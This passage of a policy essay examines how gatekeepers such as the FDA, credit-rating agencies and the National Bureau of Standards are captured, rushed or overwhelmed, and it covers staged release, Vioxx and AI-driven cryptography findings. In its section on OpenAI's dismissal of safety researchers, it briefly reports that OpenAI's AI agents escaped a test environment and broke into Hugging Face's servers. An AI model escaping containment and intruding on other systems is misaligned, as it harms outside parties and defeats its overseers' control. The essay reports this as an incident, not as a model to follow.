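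Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined what happened to drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline. They counted those that the agency later withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce their numbers, and Carpenter found that some were indeed wrong. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures, for approvals between 1993 and 2005:

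| When the FDA approved the drug | Serious safety problems, first version | Serious safety problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Near a deadline (88 drugs in the corrected data) | 14% | 15% |
| At other times (226 drugs in the corrected data) | 3% | 5% |

Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. After the correction, drugs approved near a deadline were about three times as likely to have a serious problem, down from nearly five times in the original. The percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 18 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

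The FDA also disputed how Carpenter's team had classified the drugs. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the corrected data, only 88 of the 314 drugs (28%) were classified as approved at that point, so the two sides evidently counted differently.

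A follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011; in print 2012), covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It found that approvals clustered just before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then again had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more trouble later, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had rushed. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by comparing similar drugs, but still gave the usual caveats about inferring causes from such data. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the damage occurs in the final stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks.

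Carpenter and colleagues suggest why even conscientious officials might rush decisions. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency can quickly lose resources over it, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

It also does not meet the standard for capture that Carpenter and Moss later set. Drug companies wanted faster reviews, but so did many patients, some of whom got useful drugs a year sooner. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a deadline tied to an agency's income probably reduces safety somewhat.

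### Ratings paid for by the seller

The credit-rating agencies before 2008 are a clearer example of how money can affect reviewers. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issue the bonds.

During the housing boom, banks bundled thousands of mortgages together and sold claims on the repayments in layers. Investors in the top layer received their money first, so they would lose only if very many borrowers defaulted. Whether that layer deserved a AAA rating depended mostly on how likely borrowers were to default together, as they might if house prices fell nationwide. The rating agencies' models gave that possibility little weight.

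The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

An issuer could get inflated ratings even from honest agencies by asking several for a preliminary view and hiring the most favourable. Suppose each agency has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a bad bond AAA. If their errors are independent and the issuer can choose among three, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that shopping for ratings works better for complicated products, because honest raters disagree about them more. The maker of an unfamiliar invention would have the same advantage if it could choose its own reviewer.

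Bond ratings from the early 1970s help separate the effect of payment from honest error, because Moody's was already charging issuers while its rival, Standard & Poor's, still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it too began charging issuers and its ratings rose to match. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

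Payment probably does not fully explain 2008, because some banks kept large amounts of these securities and lost heavily on them. Those banks seem to have shared the agencies' belief about house prices. James Kwak, a legal scholar writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, calls a similar process among regulators "cultural capture". Officials may adopt an industry's assumptions because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. Cultural capture is very hard to prove, since an official who agrees with an industry may find its arguments convincing. Paying the reviewers differently would not have corrected the belief about house prices, but a reviewer from outside the industry might have questioned it.

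### Reviewers' next jobs

A reviewer who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were recruiting.

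In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. On average, the prospect of a job at a private law firm seemed to make them pursue cases more aggressively, though there were signs of leniency among those based in Washington. One likely reason for the contrast with patent examiners is that litigation is public, so a tough lawyer can impress future employers, whereas few people notice when an examiner grants a weak patent.

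A total ban on moving to industry would therefore be a blunt remedy and would make it harder to recruit people who know the technology. A gatekeeper could instead bar reviewers from cases involving companies they might join, and have colleagues recheck a sample of their decisions.

### The battery additive AD-X2

A reviewer that takes no money from the maker can still come under political pressure. The National Bureau of Standards, which tested Joseph Newman's energy machine in the 1980s, had faced a much more serious dispute in 1953 over AD-X2, an additive that was supposed to prolong the life of car batteries. According to TIME, the Bureau tested AD-X2 three times and found it worthless each time. Jess Ritchie, the businessman from Oakland, California, who sold it, lobbied Congress when the Bureau's results went against him.

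In late March President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, dismissed the Bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin. Weeks suggested that the Bureau had been unfriendly to small business and said it had not been "sufficiently objective". He told senators that its scientists were ignoring "the play of the market place", by which he meant that customers kept buying the product and many were satisfied with it.

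Customers' satisfaction with the additive is weak evidence, like patients' praise for an unapproved drug. People who treated a failing battery usually recharged it too, and recharging alone might have revived it. But the Bureau also faced the difficulty of proving a negative, as its successor, NIST, acknowledges in a history of the affair. No set of tests can show that an additive will never save a failing battery, so the Bureau could show only that any benefit was too small to detect in careful trials.

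Scientists protested, and some threatened to resign. Weeks agreed to keep Astin for a few months and then, as TIME reported, kept him permanently. At Weeks's request, the National Academy of Sciences appointed 11 independent scientists to review the tests. They called the Bureau's work "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953).

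This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the maker lobbied openly and a minister acted on the complaint. The attempt failed, since the Bureau never changed its verdict. Astin was lucky that he was prominent enough for his dismissal to cause a scandal, and that other scientists could examine and judge his tests themselves. A junior reviewer whose decision rests on judgment would have much less protection.

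### The FDA's priority vouchers

In June 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced vouchers that would cut some drug reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. A drug could qualify by serving one of five national priorities, including unmet medical needs, making drugs in the United States, and affordability. By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

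FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026) describes the procedure. The agency's scientists present the application and a preliminary recommendation to a council of mostly senior officials. The council votes by simple majority and advises the director of the relevant centre, who makes a recommendation and must explain it in writing. The commissioner chairs the council but has no vote on whether a drug merits approval.

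People inside the agency described a less orderly process to AP (2026), which published its report the day after the current version of those rules took effect. They said that the senior officials' vote decided approvals and that the staff who had reviewed the data had no say in it. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals under the programme, as did Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, after looking into the legal questions. The task of signing then went to the deputy chief medical officer. An official who signs an approval certifies that the drug meets the legal standards and may later face investigations or lawsuits over it, so each of these officials had a personal reason to ask whether the process was lawful.

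The vouchers also became part of the White House's negotiations over drug prices. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both companies in time for the press conference. Lower prices are good for patients, but a company's willingness to cut them has no bearing on whether its drug is safe.

AP also reported on the review of Lilly's obesity pill. FDA staff normally take 60 days to check that an application is complete before they start reviewing it. Lilly asked the FDA to do this in one week, and they settled on two. One person involved said that when reviewers pointed out gaps in the application, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A spokesman for the health department would not discuss the case but said reviewers can "adjust timelines as needed".

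The FDA's main defence is that a voucher changes only the speed of a review. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the same legal standards apply, review teams reach their own recommendations, and the product centre makes the final decision. Those are the right rules, but they came late, as the first version is dated 5 December 2025, seven weeks after the first vouchers and four days before the first approval. The rules also don't require officials to rank the candidates, so it is hard for an outsider to check why one company got a voucher and another did not.

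Critics doubted that reviews could be made this fast without getting worse. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the short timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the programme "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence while many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast reviews anyway. Carpenter's findings add to the concern, since the deadlines he studied allowed at least six months.

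The public record supports the charge that politics affected which drugs went first, but it does not show that politics changed any verdict. It is too early to tell whether any of the 12 approvals was a mistake.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme. The health department denied it and said the pilot was continuing, but the agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. Career scientists were again managing the timelines for the nine drugs still under review. In December the department named Brenner acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

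### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An AI company usually decides which outsiders may examine its systems, and it employs most of the people who could tell those outsiders where to look. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also reviewed Anthropic's risk report, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

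By early October OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said publicly on 9 October that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It did not specify what they had done, but said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

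The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced AI models monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

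The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something against company policy. OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, including security flaws that an attacker could use. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being too helpful to a reviewer. The case therefore doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence of intent.

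The dismissals could weaken outside review even if they were fully justified. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who don't know which conversation with METR might get them fired will probably say less in all of them. OpenAI could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance and in writing with each evaluator on what staff may disclose and who settles doubtful cases.

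### Comparing the safeguards

The best evidence on paying reviewers differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group drawn from nearly 500 factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. A second team checked the auditors by repeating some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory's reading met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

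A reviewer whose income does not depend on its verdicts is still vulnerable to politicians. The National Bureau of Standards had public funding, but Weeks could still dismiss its director. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withholding its budget. A levy on the whole industry, set by law for several years at a time, would give a reviewer some protection from both companies and politicians, as long as the industry has no say in how the reviewer spends the money.

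Publishing dissent is easy, but it helps only if someone else can act on it. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab without its outside advisers' support, their public objections gave other institutions a reason for caution. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, later limited its coverage of the drug mostly to patients in trials. The voucher council has to record its votes in minutes, and the FDA publishes the council's materials if the drug is approved. Publishing the review team's recommendation beside the council's vote would be more useful, because readers could see when senior officials had overruled the scientists.

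Staff who dissent also need protection from dismissal. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety employees for reporting catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add approved evaluators, but they would have to define what an employee may share with them. Otherwise, companies would reasonably object that the law protected any leak.

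A second reviewer can help against every kind of capture, because anyone who wants a false verdict must then influence two bodies. The National Academy's committee served as a second reviewer for the Bureau in 1953, and European regulators did the same when they reviewed the 737 MAX themselves. But adding reviewers can make things worse if the seller chooses among them, as happened with the rating agencies. If all three agencies in the earlier example had to agree, and their errors were independent, the bad bond's chance of AAA would fall from 49% to 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Before 2008 their errors were not independent, because the agencies made similar assumptions about house prices. A second evaluator of an AI model should therefore use different methods from the first, and someone other than the developer should choose it and guarantee its access to the model.

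## Approving in stages and withdrawing after release

Even an honest, independent reviewer can't find a harm that takes years, or a million users, to appear. But a gatekeeper can limit how many people an invention reaches while its effects are uncertain. It might allow a small trial, then restricted use, then wider use with monitoring, and recall the invention if something goes wrong.

Suppose a drug kills one user in 1,000, and doctors recognise the problem only after about 50 deaths. If ten million people start taking it at once, about 10,000 will die. If the gatekeeper first limits sales to 100,000 people, about 100 will die, and doctors will recognise the danger before anyone else takes the drug. But the gatekeeper has to keep the limit in place until the deaths would show up. If they begin two years after the first dose and the gatekeeper lifts the limit after one year, the other 9.9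 million people will already be taking the drug when doctors discover the problem.

Restrictions can also keep a known danger away from the people it threatens. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, which Frances Kelsey had held back in the 1960s, to treat a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors and pharmacies had to register, and female patients who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

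Staged release depends on three conditions:

1. The harm is visible while few people are exposed.
2. Someone can trace the harm to the product.
3. The harm is reversible, at least in the sense that withdrawing the product stops it from spreading.

Thalidomide's injuries met the first two conditions unusually well, because missing limbs are obvious and otherwise very rare. The children did not recover, but the wave of injuries ended within about nine months of the drug's withdrawal.

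### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why these conditions are hard to meet together. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee why they should. By the time its harms are clear, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was dust from untarred roads. By the time exhaust fumes and traffic were obviously worse problems, towns had grown up around the car.

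Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem, so he advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. If a country builds ten small power stations one after another instead of a single huge one, it can fix a design fault found in the first two before it builds the third.

The dilemma does not always apply, because people sometimes foresee a harm and lose the argument. In 1925 public health scientists warned American officials that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Companies sold it anyway, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Staged release can fail in the same way, because each stage adds customers and investors who want the next one. A gatekeeper should therefore decide in advance which results would stop the expansion.

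### How often regulators revise an approval

Most of the main trials behind drug approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. In a 2017 paper whose abstract appears in katheride's *Hot Topics*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked the safety of all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The FDA added 61 boxed warnings and issued 59 safety communications, and three drugs left the market for safety reasons. These events affected 71 drugs, or 32%, and a drug's first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

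Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which companies can get based on a surrogate endpoint, and almost four times as frequent among psychiatric drugs. They were also more frequent among drugs approved near a deadline, as Carpenter's team had found. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. The easiest applications may go through fastest, so a quick review is not necessarily careless.

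Other studies give very different rates, largely because they count different things. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, included ordinary warnings on labels. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers letters to doctors in four countries, and *How safe are new drugs?* covers only Canadian withdrawals:

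| Drugs studied | What the researchers counted | Share affected | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new US drugs, 2001–2010 | Boxed warnings, safety communications, withdrawals | 32% | 3 |
| 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | The same, plus ordinary label warnings | 69% | 2 for safety |
| 185 new EU drugs, 2001–2010 | Letters to doctors, withdrawals | 29% | 5 |
| 528 new Canadian drugs, 1990–2009 | Withdrawals | 4% | 22, at least 19 for safety |

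Regulators add warnings to many drugs but withdraw few of them. A drug can be worth taking despite a newly discovered risk, so a new warning doesn't mean the approval was a mistake. Joseph Ross, who worked on the Downing study, told MDedge that the FDA's safety communications meant it was following new drugs well. That is fair, but patients who took a drug in the years before its warning had to decide whether to take it without that information.

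The rates also depend on how thoroughly people look for problems. Mooghali and colleagues found new safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis, compared with 24 of the other 39. A regulator that never revises an approval may not be checking. Regulators also disagree about how to act on the evidence. Of the 53 drugs with a letter or withdrawal in the European study, only 17 had one in all four countries. The French regulator acted on 50 of them and the Spanish regulator on 21.

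### Why Vioxx stayed on sale for five years

In May 1999 Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib), an arthritis painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. It then ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx patients had roughly half the rate of serious stomach and gut problems that naproxen patients had, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But about 20 Vioxx patients (0.5%) had heart attacks, compared with about 4 (0.1%) on naproxen. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000.

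The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck's researchers favoured the second explanation, because naproxen affects blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does. The explanation was weak, because naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks (1 − 0.1/0.5) to account for the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. But 24 heart attacks are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the published confidence interval included a reduction as small as 30%, so the trial alone could not rule the explanation out.

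The FDA added a warning to Vioxx's label in April 2002, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts. Better evidence came when Merck tested whether the drug prevented growths in the colon, this time comparing it with a placebo. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

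Those figures help explain why doctors did not notice sooner. A doctor with 50 long-term Vioxx patients would have expected about one such event without the drug and about two with it. Heart attacks are common in older people, so doctors had little reason to blame a painkiller. For the same reason, the systems that collect doctors' reports of suspected side effects are poor at detecting when a drug causes a common illness. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that these systems miss more than 90% of serious drug reactions.

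Researchers can find such harms by comparing large numbers of medical records. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, led a study of 1.39 million patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx. The study found that high doses tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death. Senator Chuck Grassley accused FDA officials of having "silenced" Graham several weeks before the withdrawal, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*.

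Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* estimates that the drug caused heart attacks or sudden cardiac death in 88,000 to 139,000 Americans. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests that it may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure comes from applying the colon trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug for much less time than the trial's patients. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that American hospital stays for heart attacks rose 18.5% while Vioxx was on sale, but this is weak evidence because cardiologists also adopted a more sensitive definition of a heart attack in 2000.

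Detecting the harm earlier through active monitoring could also have saved $773 million to $884 million in American medical costs for Vioxx alone, according to an estimate quoted in The Medicine Maker. The FDA spends about $42.5 million on this kind of monitoring. The researchers knew which drug to look at, whereas a real monitoring system must search thousands of combinations of drug and illness and will raise many false alarms. Even so, the estimated savings exceed the spending by enough to justify the monitoring. A 2007 law lets the FDA require companies to study a drug's safety after approval, and the agency now searches insurance and hospital records itself.

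### What delay costs patients

Patients can also die waiting for a drug that the regulator eventually approves. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, and called this the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new American drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to 16 after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962. He thought the law had harmed patients more than it helped them.

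The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, however, and some of the drugs that never reached the market would not have worked. When the FDA reviewed products it had approved under the old law, it found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective.

Drug fees, introduced in 1992, offer better evidence on the harm from delay because they made reviews faster without changing the legal standard. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the extra speed was worth at least 140,000 years of life, and that the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was no more than 56,000 years. They calculated the first figure by dividing an estimated economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion by $100,000 per year of life, rather than by counting lives. They also left out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, which accounted for most of Downing's safety events.

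A 1989 trial showed that doctors can harm patients by acting before they have enough evidence. Doctors had been giving heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. Researchers tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 56 of the 730 patients taking them died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

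The original drug lag has largely disappeared. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA reviewed new drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts, and usually approved them first. That comparison leaves out the years companies spend on trials before they apply, which now make up most of the delay.

A regulator can be more cautious about some drugs than others. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug would best serve patients, compared with the usual 2.5%. The answer was about 24% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and about 1% for prostate cancer. The exact figures depend on how one weighs approving a useless drug against rejecting an effective one, but the principle of adjusting the threshold to the disease is sound. It supports early restricted access for dying patients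 more strongly than faster approval of painkillers.

### How biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA

Living things are harder to recall than drugs because they reproduce. Australian officials released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles, and the country now has perhaps 200 million of the toads. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

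In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on terms for resuming the work. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned those terms into detailed guidelines.

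The NIH banned a few experiments and assigned each of the rest to one of four levels of laboratory protection, from an ordinary bench (P1) to a sealed laboratory with airlocks (P4). For riskier work it also required weakened bacteria. One strain needed nutrients not found in the human gut, so it would die if it escaped. The scientists did not know whether an escape would be dangerous, but they could use weakened bacteria to make one much easier to reverse.

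Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin's team at the NIH then tested the fear by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria. They chose a virus that infects mice at tiny doses, so any infection would be easy to detect. Mice that received live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. The team published its results in 1979. The NIH had already begun to relax its rules that January, partly because other studies had shown that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the gut. It relaxed them further over the next few years. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria.

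The controls hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team working on the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined it. Its rival, the company Genentech, used chemically synthesised DNA, which the guidelines did not cover, and made human insulin first. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted the whole affair.

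The absence of a disaster doesn't show that the early rules were necessary. But in 1974 nobody had the evidence that later made them look excessive, and the NIH loosened them when that evidence arrived. The NIH also had some advantages that other gatekeepers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them wanted NIH money, and scientists could test a dangerous scenario cheaply in mice.

### Discoveries that nobody can recall

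Unlike weakened bacteria, which die outside the laboratory, a method for breaking a code works for anyone who learns it. Such a method can also fail all three conditions for staged release. Someone who secretly reads encrypted messages may leave no sign of it, so the victims may never notice the harm or learn its cause. Nobody can make the messages private again, and an attacker may have been storing them for years in the hope of reading them later.

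A gatekeeper can still control who learns of a weakness first. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and allow perhaps 90 days for a repair before they publish. Replacing a cryptographic method takes much longer. In 2005 Chinese researchers showed that SHA-1, a method for detecting whether anyone has altered a file, was weaker than its designers intended. The main web browsers kept accepting it for websites until 2017, and NIST has given government users until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

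The AI companies faced this problem in 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

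The statement doesn't mention a pause in research. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a government request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA is reportedly considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first.

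The best argument for a pause is that the companies might not be able to keep their discoveries secret. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and the companies largely police their own security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees it.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026) argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, and she discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that researchers should take care in how they disclose a weakness in a system people are using. But she thinks that people can trust a cryptographic method only if it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that no one can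 confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories.

The companies' account supports her second point, since two of them found weaknesses separately. Suppose a hostile group has a 2% chance each month of finding the same weakness by itself. Over the two years that replacing a system might take, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. If defenders finish in one year, that chance falls to about 22%. Pausing American research changes neither figure unless the group was relying on stolen or published American work. A pause also delays the discovery of other weaknesses defenders would want to know about. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

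A short pause could make sense if a company needs time to secure its systems. Beyond that, the case for restricting publication is much stronger than the case for stopping research. Other researchers learn that there is something to find even from an announcement without details. The government's warning on 2 December had this effect, but it also led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption, according to Geo News.

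The proposed right to a first look also creates a conflict of interest, because the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones and may have reasons to keep a weakness quiet. It had already damaged trust by supplying Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number standard with a suspected back door. Companies could reduce this conflict by reporting each finding to NIST at the same time, with an agreed date by which the maintainers of the affected systems must also hear of it.

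## When inventions arrive faster than reviewers can examine them

Testing, inspection, rival experts and staged release all take reviewers' time, and AI can multiply inventions much faster than a reviewing agency can hire people. Suppose an agency has 100 reviewers who each spend 1,600 hours a year on reviews, and a proper review takes 20 hours. The agency has 160,000 hours a year, enough to review 8,000 inventions. If 24,000 arrive that year, either 16,000 have to wait or each gets less than seven hours.

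If the agency lets the excess submissions wait and the same number arrives every year, the queue will reach 48,000 after three years, which is six years' work. Shorter reviews would keep the queue empty and look better in the agency's statistics, but reviewers would miss more. The agency could also hire 200 more people, if it can find and train them, but it would fall behind again as soon as submissions grew.

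Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates how long adding staff or cutting the workload would delay a shortage of reviewers. Reviewers can keep up only while the workload, which is the number of items multiplied by the hours each one needs, is no more than the hours available. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the shortage by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works much better, and a workload that stops growing never overtakes the staff. The growth rates are assumptions, and Naito also shows that reviewers can keep up indefinitely if their capacity compounds as fast as the workload. Hiring won't achieve that, so keeping up depends largely on whether AI can speed up review as well as invention.

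### Achim's model of peer review

Research that is easy to produce can cause trouble even if the number of submissions stays the same. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) shows how in a mathematical model of a scientific journal.

Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a submission's scope, meaning how large and ambitious it is. The editor announces in advance how thoroughly reviewers will examine submissions of each scope. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to establish more sound knowledge.

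The editor would like to save the most thorough reviews for the best researchers, who are more willing to take on large projects. Weaker researchers want those reviews too, but the work required stops them from submitting something equally large. Suppose a weak researcher would gain six units from getting the thorough review instead of the brief one. If each extra page takes half a unit of effort, the editor can keep weak researchers out by demanding 12 extra pages. If AI cuts that effort to a twentieth of a unit, the editor has to demand 120 extra pages, and the reviewers have to read them all.

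The editor can instead reduce the gain from imitation by reviewing large projects less thoroughly and small ones more thoroughly, but then reviewers spend more of their time on weaker work. Achim proves that once production is easy enough, making it even easier never increases the knowledge that reviewers can establish in a given number of hours, and may reduce it. This holds even if the editor always chooses the best available policy. Volunteer reviewers who see that they achieve less per hour then offer fewer hours, which makes the loss larger.

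The result depends mainly on the editor not knowing how good each researcher's work is. If the editor knew, making research easier to produce would never reduce the knowledge established. Achim also assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but no quicker to check, and that nobody pays for reviews. He doesn't estimate how easy production must become before the decline begins. The decline can level off if the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart.

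Some evidence suggests that editors are losing sophisticated writing as a useful signal. Achim cites work by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that it was associated with a better chance of publication for manuscripts written by people, but a worse chance for those written with AI help.

The model fits journals better than it fits other gatekeepers. Patent examiners are paid, so they won't withdraw their time as unpaid journal reviewers might, though an applicant with a weak idea can now produce a long, detailed application with little effort. The model fits drug approval worst. A company can use AI to write a polished application for a useless drug, but it can't easily imitate the results of a large trial, because it still has to recruit patients and the drug still has to help them.

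### What patent examiners do with less time

A US patent examiner must grant an application unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse it. Time pressure should therefore produce more false approvals than false rejections, and researchers have tested this prediction.

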